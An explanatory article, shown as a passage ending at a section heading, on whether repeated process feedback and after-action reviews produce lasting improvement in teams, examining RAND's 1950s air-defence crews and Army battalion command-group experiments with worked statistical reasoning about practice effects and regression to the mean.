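# Repeated process feedback and lasting improvement in teams and AI agents

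## What is process feedback, and how is lasting improvement told apart from practice?

Process feedback is information about how a group worked, such as who told whom what, how the members made their plan, and how they caught their errors. Outcome feedback covers only the result, such as a score or a win or loss. The U.S. Army has organised much of its unit training around process feedback since the 1970s, and hospitals, wildland fire agencies and businesses have tried to copy the practice. People who supervise AI agents (language models that use tools to work through long tasks) give something similar when they read an agent's work and write back what went wrong. In all these settings, people hope that repeated feedback on how a group works will improve its work, and that the improvement will last after the observer has left.

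Whether process feedback causes lasting improvement is difficult to check because groups get better at most tasks simply by repeating them. A team that receives feedback after every attempt would probably have improved without it. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the improvement came from the feedback, and how much of that part lasts.

Suppose a battalion loses a simulated battle in which an enemy column crosses an unguarded bridge. If an observer tells the commander and staff officers who directed the battle "you lost", that is outcome feedback. They already knew that, and they still have to guess whether they had too few tanks, put them in the wrong place, or met a better opponent. If the observer instead says "the intelligence officer knew of the bridge and the company commanders did not", that is process feedback. It identifies what information wasn't passed on and between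 whom, so the staff can agree on a rule for passing on such reports before the next battle. This feedback is more likely to be wrong than "you lost" because it implies a cause, and the battalion might have lost even if the company commanders had known about the bridge.

Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, a history of feedback in Army training, make the same distinction between "product" measures, such as the number of vehicles each side lost, and "process" measures, such as the share of tasks a unit performed to standard. Some of the researchers who designed realistic battle exercises in the 1970s thought outcomes alone gave soldiers all the information they needed. The developers of SIMNET, a network of tank simulators from the 1980s, wanted no instructors, arguing that combat has none.

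Trials with light infantry squads show that observing how a team works can help explain its results in a way that outcome measures alone cannot. Researchers placed a data collector on the far side of a danger area, a stretch of ground that the squad had to cross. When squads had trained in the conventional way, he usually heard them coming and saw most of the men before the first one crossed. When squads had trained in new exercises, with a discussion after each, he usually heard nothing and saw very few of the men. These quieter squads also won more often and lost fewer men.

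Research on teams has concentrated on feedback about results. *Feedback, a powerful lever in teams* (2012), a review by Catherine Gabelica and colleagues, covered 59 empirical articles from universities and workplaces. Most of them studied outcome feedback, which psychologists call knowledge of results. Far fewer studied process feedback, and none compared the two. There were good arguments that teams learn more from process feedback than from outcome feedback, but as of 2012 that literature contained no direct test of the claim.

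### The after-action review

The best-known way to give a team process feedback is the after-action review, also called a debrief. It is a structured discussion, held after an exercise, of what the group planned, what happened, why, and what to change. Morrison and Meliza trace it to two methods, one the Army admired and one it had come to dislike.

The admired method came from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became an Army historian in the Second World War. He could not reconstruct a battle from official records, so he gathered the men who had fought in it as soon as the fighting ended and led them through the events with questions. By the end of the war, he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these group interviews in the European theatre alone.

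Before the 1970s, human umpires decided who had won a training battle by weighing factors such as numbers, speed and the noise the attackers made. Well after the battle, the senior umpire gave a critique, lecturing the unit on its mistakes. The soldiers had little reason to believe him and often resented the critique.

A better record of who had shot whom made a better discussion possible. In 1973 the Army fielded a system for infantry squads called SCOPES, which put a six-power telescope on every rifle and a number on every helmet. A soldier with an opponent in his sights fired a blank and reported the opponent's number to a controller. That controller radioed another on the opposing side, who declared the man a casualty. During early trials of such systems, soldiers began to gather voluntarily to work out what had happened. The Army's behavioural research institute built the first after-action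 reviews around SCOPES and its successor for tanks and mixed units, REALTRAIN, in the mid-1970s. Lasers later replaced the telescopes, and the National Training Center in California, which held its first force-on-force exercises in 1982, made the review its main form of feedback.

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the procedure into four parts, which the lost bridge can illustrate:

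1. The facilitator and the unit go over what the plan called for, using the orders and the training objectives. (The companies were to stop the enemy west of the river.)
2. They establish what happened, and collect accounts from as many positions as they can, including the opposing force. (The enemy commander explains that he found a bridge with nobody on it.)
3. They decide what was right and wrong with what happened. (The intelligence officer had the report an hour earlier and logged it. No one sent it on.)
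4. They settle how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for the change.

A platoon needs 30 to 45 minutes for a review, a company about an hour, and a battalion about two. A formal review has a prepared site, maps and perhaps video. An informal one needs almost nothing. In the guide's example, a squad leader goes over a skirmish with his men, using pinecones to represent them. The U.S. Army still trains this way. According to its *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), the latest circular on the subject also covers follow-up, which can mean immediate retraining or a change to the unit's standing procedures.

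Army doctrine distinguishes an after-action review from a "critique", meaning a lecture in which an umpire gives only his own view, covers only errors and leaves little room for reply. According to the Army's guide, soldiers learn and remember more when they work out for themselves what happened. The word is also useful in its wider, ordinary sense, in which an observer who raises a problem with the staff's work has critiqued them, whether he states the problem or asks questions that lead them to it.

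In the Army, the critique typically comes from a trainer who watched the exercise and does not belong to the unit. Commanders try to find a trainer who ranks at least as high as the leader he will assess, though experience matters more than rank. The unit's own leader can also give the critique, and in hospitals the team leader usually does. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, part of a teamwork programme from the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes debriefs of about three minutes or less that the team leader starts and runs from a checklist.

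A team can also give itself feedback. *Feedback and team training* (Blickensderfer, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 1994) proposed "team self-correction" to avoid some of the difficulties of giving feedback to teams. Morrison and Meliza describe a version for large planning exercises, where outside observers are too expensive and much of the work is mental. Each member of a staff section independently rates the section's performance. The section leader then brings the members together, picks out the largest disagreements between their ratings and has them discuss these until they agree.

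These arrangements differ in what they can reveal. An outsider who has listened to every radio channel knows about the bridge at once, but a staff reviewing itself will find out only if the intelligence officer and a company commander are both in the room and one of them brings it up. Gabelica, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Team Reflexivity after Feedback*, define team feedback as information from external agents about actions, events, processes or behaviours, which includes what the outsider reports but excludes the self-review. The Army's version only partly fits that definition, since the facilitator comes from outside but tries to get the unit to do most of the talking. If a unit improves afterwards, the cause could be what the observer knew or the half hour of conversation.

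It could also belong to neither. The Army evaluated SCOPES and REALTRAIN in a series of studies in the 1970s and found that they trained soldiers well, but it evaluated each as a package. The quiet squads at the danger area had trained with both new equipment and reviews, and nobody tested the reviews separately. More than thirty years later, Bliss, Minnis and colleagues (2011), in *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process*, still described investigations of the review's effectiveness as "few and anecdotal". That seems a fair description of what the Army knew about its own reviews, but it is too harsh on research into team feedback in general, which by then included dozens of studies. They rightly called for studies of whether what units learn in reviews transfers to later performance.

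### Why a rising score proves little

Suppose a staff fights a series of exercises with a critique after each, as staffs did in the Army's experiments with command groups, and scores higher on the last than on the first. Without a comparison group, that gain can't safely be credited to the critiques. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1966) examines 16 research designs against 12 common threats to valid inference. It calls measuring a single group before and after a "one-group pretest-posttest design" and classes it as "pre-experimental". For teams under repeated critique, five rival explanations are the most serious.

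Practice is the obvious alternative explanation for a team's improvement. By the last exercise, the officers know the map, the radio procedures and one another's habits. They have also learned how the simulator works, which raises their scores but would not help them in a war. For this reason, Army facilitators have a rule to discuss "tactics, not gaming." Even the first measurement counts as practice. The textbook section *Threats to internal validity* explains that taking the first test can by itself change the score on the second, which methodologists call a testing effect.

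Regression to the mean is less obvious and catches experienced people. Any score is part skill and part luck, and very bad luck seldom strikes twice running. Where scores on two occasions have the same average and the same spread, the best guess for a team's next score is

average + r × (last score − average)

where r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions. With invented figures, let the average be 50 and r be 0.5. A team that has just scored 30 will then score 50 + 0.5 × (30 − 50) = 40 next time, on average. That is a rise of 10 points with no feedback and no learning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard illustration in a 1974 article that Decision Science News quotes. Flight instructors had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one, and had concluded that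 criticism works and praise backfires. Both changes would have occurred if the instructors had kept quiet. The trap is open wherever a commander sends the worst units for extra coaching, or an observer saves the longest critique for the worst day. It closes if every team enters the study regardless of its score, because then the lucky and the unlucky cancel out in the average.

The choice of when to stop can also mislead. In what the Army calls lane training, a unit runs a task, reviews it and repeats it until it reaches the desired proficiency. This is a sensible way to train, but the final result is not evidence of lasting improvement, because a series that stops at the first good run always ends well, even when that run was lucky.

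Scores may also rise because the later scenarios are easier. Simulated battles vary in difficulty, particularly against human opponents, who play better on some days than others. A gain of several points may only mean that the last battle had flatter ground and a less alert enemy. Trainers also often make exercises harder as a unit improves, so a flat score can hide real progress. Researchers deal with both problems by rotating the order, so that each scenario comes early for some teams and late for others.

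The people who give the scores can also bias them, even if they are honest. The Army's observer watches the exercise, keeps the record and leads the review, so the person best placed to rate the staff is also the one who has been correcting it. He expects progress and would like to see some. Judging whether the staff shared information promptly leaves more room for bias than counting vehicles destroyed, because an observer who remembers correcting the staff on this will notice every report that now gets through. Where judgement is unavoidable, raters can score recordings in shuffled order without knowing which exercise came first or which teams had a critique.

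The last rival explanation is that teams learn what the evaluator is measuring. It is the most awkward one because the feedback itself reveals this. Suppose the evaluator counts the reports that the staff passes to the companies. A staff that is told about the missing report will pass on more reports, and its score will rise whether or not the company commanders are better informed. In Army training, this is partly intended. The Army publishes performance measures for each task and gives them to the whole unit beforehand because it wants soldiers to learn the published standard. In an experiment, though, if only the critiqued teams find out what is on the checklist, they gain an advantage unrelated to working better together.

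### Subtracting the practice effect

Most of these rivals act on any team that goes through the exercises, with critique or without. The remedy is to run a second set of teams through the same exercises on the same schedule with no outside feedback, and subtract:

feedback-specific gain = (after − before, with feedback) − (after − before, practice only)

"Practice only" still includes feedback. Morrison and Meliza distinguish intrinsic feedback, which comes from the task itself, from extrinsic feedback, which someone adds. A staff with no critic still sees its tanks destroyed and can learn from that. Such learning is part of the practice effect, and the formula rightly does not count it as an effect of the critic.

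In this invented example, two sets of teams start with an average score of 50 and fight four exercises. One set receives a critique after each exercise, and the other receives none. Two months later, with no critique in between, all the teams fight the old scenario again and then one that is new to them.

| Invented scores | Before | After four exercises | Two months later, old scenario | Two months later, new scenario |
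|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiqued teams | 50 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Practice-only teams | 50 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Looking only at the critiqued teams would show a gain of 20 points. The practice-only teams gained 12 points, so the gain specific to feedback is (70 − 50) − (62 − 50) = 8 points. Two months later, it is (66 − 50) − (61 − 50) = 5 points. On the new scenario, the critiqued teams score one point higher than the practice-only teams.

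Retesting teams on the old scenario after two months is a retention test, which measures the same skill after feedback has stopped. Testing them on the new scenario is a transfer test, which uses a task that was not part of the feedback. A feedback-specific gain is a durable improvement if it survives a retention test, and in the stronger sense it must survive a transfer test too. The critiques in this invented example produced a durable improvement of 5 points in how well teams fight one particular battle, but barely improved how well they fight in general. Whether the table supports "critique works" or "critique hardly works" therefore depends on which column is used.

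The last column has no "before" score to subtract because no team attempted the new scenario at the start. The 1-point difference is a fair estimate only because the two sets of teams began equal. The practice-only teams' score of 59 doesn't show that practice transferred well, since the new scenario may just be easy. Only a third set of teams, with no training, could settle that.

Studies score teams on different scales, so researchers compare results using an effect size, d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 10 points, the critiqued teams lead by a d of 0.8 after four exercises, 0.5 at the retention test and 0.1 on the new scenario.

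### The design that answers the question

A convincing experiment has five parts: random assignment of teams, a practice-only group, withdrawal of feedback, a delayed test and a new task. Random assignment is needed because commanders who volunteer their staffs for critique probably run them differently from those who don't. It also makes regression to the mean affect both groups equally, so subtracting the practice-only group's improvement from the feedback group's removes it. Feedback has to be withdrawn because, while the critic is still present, a team's score reflects both its skill and the critic's help. For example, a staff told this morning that it failed to pass on a report about a bridge will watch for bridges this afternoon. The test is delayed because skills fade and, according to one theory, frequent feedback can even weaken retention. A new task shows whether the staff has learned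 to pass on reports in general or only those about bridges.

Subtracting the practice-only teams' improvement still leaves two other possible explanations for the difference. Raters may favour teams they know received the critique, so they must not know which teams did. The critique may also reveal the scoring checklist. If it does, the practice-only teams must see the checklist too, or the final test must score something that was never on it.

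What an experiment measures also depends on what the practice-only teams do while the others have their review. If they rest, it measures the value of the whole procedure, including an extra half hour spent thinking about the task, whereas if they discuss the exercise among themselves, it measures only what the outsider adds. Both are useful to know, but the results can differ a good deal, so studies of critique may seem to conflict simply because their comparison teams did different things.

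A new task can differ from the training task a little or a lot. For the Army, transfer ultimately means better performance in combat, which no experiment can test. In general, the more closely training resembles the real task, the more carries over. A second map with the same enemy and mission is a mild test of transfer, while a different mission with a different way to lose is a hard test. A small effect on the hard test would be stronger evidence of transfer than a large effect on the mild one.

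These experiments need many teams, mainly because a team counts as one observation however many people are in it. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the experiment compares only final scores, it needs about 25 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the invented 8-point effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 5-point effect at the retention test takes more than 60 teams per group, and detecting the 1-point effect on the new scenario takes nearly 1,600, which is more battalion staffs than any army could provide. Adjusting for starting scores reduces these numbers, but not to the ten or twenty teams that a researcher can usually get. With so few teams, a finding of "no significant transfer" is compatible with either no transfer or a substantial amount.

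## What happened when military crews and staffs were critiqued after every exercise?

Two American military research programmes gave teams repeated feedback, but both studied very few teams. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that served the U.S. Air Force, studied four air-defence crews between 1952 and 1954. Thirty years later, the Army's behavioural research institute studied five battalion command groups (a commander and the staff officers who direct a battle with him) and compared them with five it had studied earlier. Both sets of researchers saw large improvements and attributed much of the improvement to feedback. Their evidence that the teams improved was stronger than their evidence that feedback was the cause.

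### RAND's air-defence crews

In 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist who advised RAND, proposed a study of how groups of people work with machines under stress. The psychologists Robert Chapman and William Biel and the mathematician Allen Newell joined him. They built a near-copy of the Air Force radar station at Tacoma, Washington, at the back of a billiard hall in Santa Monica. The crew watched radar screens, worked out which aircraft were hostile and sent fighters to intercept them. RAND's machines printed the aircraft as patterns of 1s and 8s on a roll of paper that moved forward every thirty seconds inside a lit box, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company that grew out of the laboratory. One exercise contained about 800 flights.

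Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, explained that the experiments were based on the idea that a crew that wants to succeed, and knows how well it has just done, will notice when it falls short and change its own procedures to improve. So the researchers reported the results to the crew, left the procedures largely to the men, and kept making the problems harder.

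The researchers did this four times. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, gives the dates. In the first run, code-named Casey, 28 college students staffed the station from February to June 1952. The researchers mainly wanted to see how an organisation behaves, and the students' performance surprised them. Baum writes that the students coped however much the researchers raised the difficulty, and they did better than the Air Force crews the researchers had watched in the field. The Air Force supplied its own crew for the next run, Cowboy, in early 1953. These men worked eight hours a day for about five weeks and learned to handle problems that Marzocco thought impossible for a crew without such training.

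Two more runs with military crews, Cobra and Cogwheel, followed in 1954. RAND filmed Cogwheel, and the film follows forty men as they develop into an organisation (Chapman and Weiner, 1955, *Cogwheel*). Chapman's summary describes every experiment as having about forty men and lasting about six weeks. This must be a rough average, since Casey had fewer men and lasted four months, while Cogwheel lasted two weeks.

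The researchers gave the whole crew its results at once, then debriefed it using records of what the men had done. They discussed the whole station's performance and avoided evaluating or criticising individuals. The results were outcome feedback, and reviewing the recorded actions must have added some process feedback, but neither Chapman nor Baum separates the two.

By Chapman's account, the crews became able to handle several times their original load. They learned to tell important information from unimportant and found shortcuts in processing it. With hundreds of aircraft in the air, an operator who plots every one with equal care soon runs out of time, so recognizing those that cannot matter leaves more time for those that might.

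Chapman attributed the learning to "practice, under realistic conditions, and knowledge of results". RAND's experiments could not separate the effect of practice from that of knowing the results, because every crew that practised also heard how it had done.

The crews were also unusually absorbed in the work. Baum quotes a story from *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and Biel, 1959) about an officer who slipped off a platform during an attack and broke his leg. The crew carried on, and the researchers did not find out for ten minutes. The officer came back the next day in a cast. People who cared that much would probably have looked for ways to save time even without debriefings.

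The several-fold gain is also hard to interpret because a crew can't show it can handle a heavier load until it is given one. If the early problems were well within the crew's reach, part of the rise in measured capacity came from the researchers raising the load. Part of it may also have been specific to the simulator. RAND computed its problems in advance, since the crew's actions barely affected the incoming traffic, and a crew that learned which tracks it could safely ignore may have learned something about how RAND wrote its problems.

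The researchers did not hold the treatment constant either. The four wrote their 1959 paper as the story of a search, including their experimental mistakes and changes of method. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account of the laboratory, describes the psychologists struggling to keep their distance from the crews because the simulation required constant intervention. This was acceptable for exploratory work, but it means that "debriefing" in these experiments refers to a changing mixture of things the researchers thought might help.

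The Air Force was convinced anyway. In May 1953 a joint study group recommended a System Training Program, with realistic simulated raids and immediate results for the whole team. Air Force headquarters asked for a field test in one air division before paying for more. The test began in August 1954 and showed that the equipment was unsuitable without changes. Marzocco nonetheless thought the training itself was clearly working, and named four generals who had watched it and recognised its importance. In October, ten months before the equipment passed a second test, the Air Force approved the programme for about 150 radar sites. It based this decision on four uncontrolled runs and the opinion of experienced observers. Marzocco describes no comparison between sites with and without the programme.

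### How the better battle staffs differed

If RAND's crews improved because they handled information better, groups that handle information well should win more often. RAND could not check this because it ran one crew at a time, on problems that kept changing. *Factors in Organizational Effectiveness* (Olmstead, 1972) describes a study in which ten groups faced the same problem. Olmstead worked for the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO), a nonprofit that did research for the Army. In each group, twelve experienced officers acted as the commanders and staff of a light infantry battalion for eight hours.

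The researchers collected every message, about 1,250 per group. They assigned each message to one of seven processes and scored how well the group had carried out that process. Field-grade officers judged how fully each group had accomplished its mission. Scores on five of the processes correlated strongly with mission success: 0.92 for sensing what was happening, 0.79 for passing that information on, 0.78 for making decisions, 0.75 for telling others how to carry them out, and 0.70 for carrying them out. With ten groups, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

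The correlation was weak for keeping the group steady while it changed (0.22) and for finding out the results of the group's own actions, which Olmstead called feedback (0.18). The feedback figure isn't evidence against critique from outside, because nobody gave any in this study. It is also very imprecise, since with ten groups the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Olmstead also changed the mission abruptly partway through. The quality of the groups' work dropped, more so in the five least effective groups. The pressure increased again in the last phase, but the five most effective groups returned to their starting level, while the others recovered only slightly.

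This is good evidence that how information moves through a staff, which an observer can watch, is related to winning. It doesn't show whether giving the staff feedback on it helps. Capable officers may both communicate well and win battles, in which case coaching a weak staff to send better messages might not improve its results. Olmstead expected training in these processes to bring clear improvements, but his study did not include any training.

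The Army's institute next looked for weaknesses in real staffs. In *Battalion Command Group Performance in Simulated Combat*, Barber and Kaplan (1979) had observers rate 27 battalion command groups on 50 tasks in a computer-driven battle simulator. Barber and Kaplan then identified 14 tasks that the groups did badly and on which low ratings tended to accompany low overall ratings. Most of these tasks concerned intelligence, communication, planning, and concentrating combat power at the right time and place. However, the same observers rated both the tasks and overall performance, so a good general impression of a group would have raised both ratings and made the tasks look more important than they were. The institute used this research to choose what to rate in the feedback experiment that followed.

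### Five battalions with outside feedback

*Command and Control Training in the Combined Arms Tactical Training Simulator* (Thomas, Kaplan and Barber, 1984) describes five battalion command groups that went through four one-day simulated battles between December 1982 and March 1983. The key officers held the same posts as in their real battalions and worked in a mock headquarters with radios and telephones. Their company commanders sat in the control room, where they turned the battalion's orders into instructions for the computer's operators and reported back what happened. A permanent team of controllers played both the brigade headquarters above the battalion and the enemy.

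On the first and last days, each group had to delay an attacking enemy in the Fulda Gap in West Germany. Three battalions began in the north and two in the south, and each fought on the neighbouring stretch of ground on the last day. The researchers kept the weather, the radio jamming and the initial ratio of forces equivalent. On the two days in between, the groups fought in the desert, where one of their missions was to advance towards the enemy.

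The feedback came in three forms:

- At the end of the first three days, a controller replayed the main events of the battle on a video display.
- The officers and company commanders then held an after-action review, in which they gave their own accounts of the battle.
- On the morning after the first battle, and again after the third, the groups had private feedback conferences. After the first battle, researchers showed the battalion commander which information had failed to get through and how observers had rated his group, and they recommended solutions. Each of the other principal staff officers met the controller who had played his counterpart at brigade. The conferences after the third battle covered which problems the staff had solved, which were new, and what to do about them.

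To measure how well information flowed, the controllers briefed six staff officers separately at the start of the day and gave each some facts that the others did not hear. One officer might learn where the battalion was to go after pulling back, and another how many attack helicopters it could count on. The staff then planned for three or four hours and briefed the company commanders. Afterwards everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the facts. A company commander could answer correctly only if the officer who had heard the fact had passed it on. The test was therefore a fairly direct measure of the staff's process, and it did not depend on anyone's opinion of how the planning went.

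During the battle, the controllers inserted "probes", small realistic events that called for a response, such as a sign that a neighbouring unit was under chemical attack. They scored each response as correct or incorrect. Four retired officers, all lieutenant colonels or above, later read the results of each battle, including losses, ground given up and the quality of the staff's intelligence, and scored mission accomplishment from 0 to 100. The controllers, the group's own officers and the company commanders also rated the group's work on a nine-point scale.

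| Measure | First day | Last day | Rise in the earlier experiment, without outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts that reached the staff from brigade | 85% | 89% | Not significant |
| Required facts that spread within the command group | 51% | 66% | Not significant |
| Required facts that reached company commanders | 42% | 67% | Not significant |
| Probes answered correctly | 63% | 80% | Not measured |
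| Mission score (0–100) | 41.7 | 67.1 | Not significant |
| Controllers' rating (1–9) | 4.00 | 6.39 | Significant |

The company commanders gained most. On the first day, they had heard fewer than half of the facts they needed before going into battle, and on the last day about two thirds. The share of favourable comments from the controllers who listened to the briefings rose from 27% on the first day to 76% on the last. The officers and the company commanders also came to rate the officers' group more highly.

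### Counting battalions instead of judges

Thomas and colleagues reported a significant rise on every measure. For the mission score, this depends on whose disagreement they measured the rise against. Here are the results for each battalion:

| Battalion | Probes correct, first and last day | Mission score, first and last day | Change in mission score | Controllers' rating, first and last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
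| 1 | 48%, 92% | 66.5, 24.5 | −42 | 3.80, 5.54 |
| 2 | 64%, 78% | 23.75, 80.5 | +56.75 | 3.80, 6.77 |
| 3 | 63%, 83% | 24.25, 70.75 | +46.5 | 4.16, 6.21 |
| 4 | 61%, 85% | 52.75, 80 | +27.25 | 4.29, 7.23 |
| 5 | 80%, 64% | 41.25, 79.75 | +38.5 | 3.94, 6.20 |

Four battalions fought much better on the last day and one fought much worse. The average change is 25.4 points, and the changes have a standard deviation of 39.2. Whether such an average could easily have arisen by chance depends on how large it is compared with its own uncertainty, which a t statistic expresses:

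t = average change ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of battalions) = 25.4 ÷ (39.2 ÷ √5) ≈ 1.45

With five battalions, and so four degrees of freedom, t must be at least 2.13 to be significant at the 5% level, even in a one-tailed test for improvement. If the four days had no effect, a t as high as the observed one would still occur about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true average change runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 74.

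Thomas and colleagues got a different answer because they used separate scores from the four retired officers who judged the battles. Each judge had scored all ten battles, and the report's test compared the average rise with how much the judges disagreed about the rise. They hardly disagreed. Three gave nearly identical scores, with correlations of 0.94 or more, and the fourth's scores were similar. The ratio was 14.79, which is significant. Dividing instead by how much the battalions differed, using figures from the report's appendix, gives 6451.6 ÷ 3072.9, or about 2.10, and the square root of that is the 1.45 above.

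The judges' agreement shows that these particular battles went better on average on the last day, and any panel of retired officers would probably have said the same. For a claim about what the training does for battalions in general, however, the sample is only five, and adding more judges would not enlarge it. Similarly, weighing five dieters on several scales can show precisely how much weight they lost, but not whether a sixth person would lose any.

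The battles may still have improved. Without Battalion 1, the average rise is 42 points, with a t of nearly 7. But a battalion can't be dropped after its score is known, and a commander considering the training would want to know that one of the five scores collapsed. The collapse may have been bad luck. Battalion 1 had the best first battle and the others had more room to rise, so some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean.

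Thomas and colleagues found the rise for the probes significant when they compared it with variation among staff sections within battalions. When the rise is compared with variation among battalions, t is about 1.75, again short of the 2.13 needed for significance. Their test is defensible if gains vary between battalions no more than chance variation within battalions would produce, but five battalions are too few to establish that.

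The information-flow results hold up, since the researchers had used the battalion as the unit of analysis all along. The results for facts spreading within the command group (t = 4.97) and facts reaching the company commanders (t = 4.96) would both pass a stricter two-tailed test, but the small rise in facts received from brigade (t = 2.21) would not.

The controllers' ratings pass most easily, with a t of nearly 10, but they deserve the least trust. The controllers had spent days correcting these staffs and knew which day was the last. When they rated several tasks separately, they gave similar marks to each, with a typical correlation of 0.80 between tasks. Controllers who sat together agreed closely (0.88 and 0.90), while those at different stations agreed far less, down to 0.25. Thomas and colleagues suggested that each station had its own view of the exercise, but controllers who sat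 together may also have talked to each other.

In two of the five battalions, a measure of how the staff worked moved in the opposite direction from the battle result. Battalion 1's mission score fell by 42 points, but the controllers rated it 1.74 points higher than on the first day. They may have been right, since a staff can work better and still lose, and its score on the probes nearly doubled. Battalion 5 handled fewer probes correctly but fought a far better battle. These are too few cases to overturn Olmstead's correlations, but they are a reason to hesitate before treating a better process score as a sign of a better battle.

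### The earlier experiment as a comparison group

None of these figures separates the effect of feedback from that of practice. To estimate how much of the gain came from feedback, Thomas and colleagues went back to their own 1983 experiment. Five battalion command groups had fought for four days in the same simulator, and the only feedback arranged for them was a short after-action review that they ran themselves at the end of each day. Neither their information flow nor their battle results improved significantly. Their ratings of themselves rose significantly, as did the controllers' ratings of them, but their company commanders saw no significant improvement.

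The staffs and the professionals watching them believed the staffs were improving, but the measures that didn't depend on anyone's impression showed no reliable change. This is the most useful finding in the comparison. It gives a strong reason to discount the ratings in both experiments and casts some doubt on the judgment of the generals who had been impressed by RAND's crews.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that the diagnostic feedback was probably responsible for much of the improvement in the later battalions, but allowed that other differences between the experiments might have contributed. Nobody assigned battalions to the two experiments at random, so the later five may have had better staffs or quicker learners. In the earlier experiment, the researchers gave the second information-flow questionnaire on the third day, when those groups had had one day less to practise. They had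 also designed that experiment to measure how much the balance of forces, the weather, the type of mission and similar conditions affected results. Varying those conditions makes scores vary too, which can easily hide a real improvement.

A significant rise in one experiment and a non-significant rise in another also do not show that the two rises differ significantly. Suppose, with invented figures, that five battalions gain 15 points with feedback and five gain 12 without it, and that each average has a standard error of 6 points. The first gain is significant (t = 2.5) and the second is not (t = 2.0). A reader who saw only the significance levels could conclude that training works only with feedback, when feedback had added 3 points and may well have added nothing. Thomas and colleagues gave only significance levels for the earlier experiment, so readers cannot calculate the difference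 from their report.

If gains in the earlier experiment were as consistent across battalions as in the later one, a rise of more than about 6 points in facts shared within the command group would have been significant there. The rise with feedback was 15 points, so on that assumption it was at least 8 or 9 points larger than the earlier rise. That difference would be significant in a direct one-tailed test, and the same reasoning holds for the company commanders. It doesn't hold for the mission score, where the difference in gains would have had a t of about 1.0 even if the earlier battalions had not improved at all.

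There is fairly good evidence that outside feedback helped get information to the people who needed it, provided the two sets of battalions were comparable, but only weak evidence that it helped win the battle. The measure that improved most convincingly was also one on which the battalions had received their own results. After the first conference, each commander knew that the researchers were counting how many facts his officers passed on, and he could respond by reading every fact aloud at the briefing. This would be teaching to the test if the facts were trivial, but the officers rated the required facts on average about midway between moderately important and essential, and a company commander who doesn't know them is worse off in a real battle too. The earlier battalions also knew that the test existed, because they had filled in the questionnaire on their first day, but they didn't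 receive their score or have someone go over it with them.

The researchers did not give the battalions their mission scores, although the replays showed everyone how the battle had gone. The mission score is therefore the better test of whether critiquing the staff's process improved anything beyond the process itself, but five battalions were too few to give a definite answer.

*Improvement in Command Group Performance as a Result of Diagnostic Feedback*, by Thomas, Barber and Kaplan, reports that five battalion command groups improved on every measure over four one-day exercises. These are the same five battalions, so this is not a second experiment with the same result. The abstract also describes the earlier experiment as one "where no feedback was provided", although those groups held reviews every day. The comparison therefore tests only what outsiders add to a staff's own review,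 but someone who read only the abstract would think it tests the whole procedure.

### The Army's advice on feedback

Three years later, Garlinger (1987) reviewed the research on feedback for the Army's institute in *Feedback Principles for Command Group Training*. Garlinger described the finding more definitely, citing the five-battalion experiment as having shown that outside feedback can make command-group training more effective. Garlinger thought the after-action reviews of the time wasted this opportunity. They gave the staff general observations about the battle but little objective information about how well it had done its own tasks, and the people who ran them varied widely in how closely they followed sound principles.

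Garlinger recommends that each staff member receive feedback on his own tasks and that the staff also receive feedback as a group. The feedback should come at the end of each exercise or at a natural break, and always before the staff begins a new battle. It should refer to goals that the members helped set beforehand. It should cover both strengths and mistakes, with examples of what people did and other courses of action they could have taken. The presenter should acknowledge any outside circumstances that contributed to a failure, and should be someone the staff considers competent and unthreatening.

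The reasoning behind much of this comes from a model by the psychologists Ilgen, Fisher and Taylor. In their model, feedback changes what people do only if they first perceive it correctly, then accept it, and then believe they can respond. People may no longer connect late feedback with what they did, and they can interpret vague feedback as they like. Criticism makes people defensive, although one study that Garlinger cites found it more credible when it referred to specific behaviour.

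This model describes an individual, but the members of a staff depend on one another. The intelligence officer may accept that he held on to a report, while the operations officer goes on making plans without asking for one. Garlinger's advice also differs from the practice at RAND, whose researchers deliberately avoided evaluating individuals. The Army gave its five battalions both group reviews and private conferences for individual members. Neither programme compared a crew or staff that received individual criticism with one that did not, so the decision whether to criticise individuals rested on judgement.

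Much of Garlinger's advice also depends on someone recording what each staff member did, scoring it and having the results ready within hours. Most methods of the time relied on people to collect and clean up the data by hand, and Garlinger hoped computers would eventually do it fast enough.

According to Garlinger, corps and division staffs, which sit above the battalions in these experiments, trained together only about twice a year because large exercises cost so much and the staffs had other work. A staff therefore had to retain whatever it learned from a critique for about six months before the next one. Thomas and colleagues last tested their battalions on the fourth day, just after the officers' second round of conferences.

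## Do critiqued teams improve more than teams that only practise?

Critiqued teams do improve more, at least over a few hours or days. In the better-controlled studies, teams that hold a debrief after each attempt finish roughly half a standard deviation ahead of teams that only repeat the task. Much of their improvement still comes from practice. In one experiment with 123 student teams, practice accounted for a little over half of the debriefed teams' gain. Without a comparison group, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the debrief.

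Studying five battalions at a time could not have shown whether critiqued teams improve more than teams that only practise. Later researchers worked mostly with medical staff, students and small military units, who are easier to recruit than battalion commanders, but many of their studies are also small. A meta-analysis is meant to make up for this by converting each result to an effect size d and averaging them, with more weight for larger samples.

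### What the meta-analyses averaged

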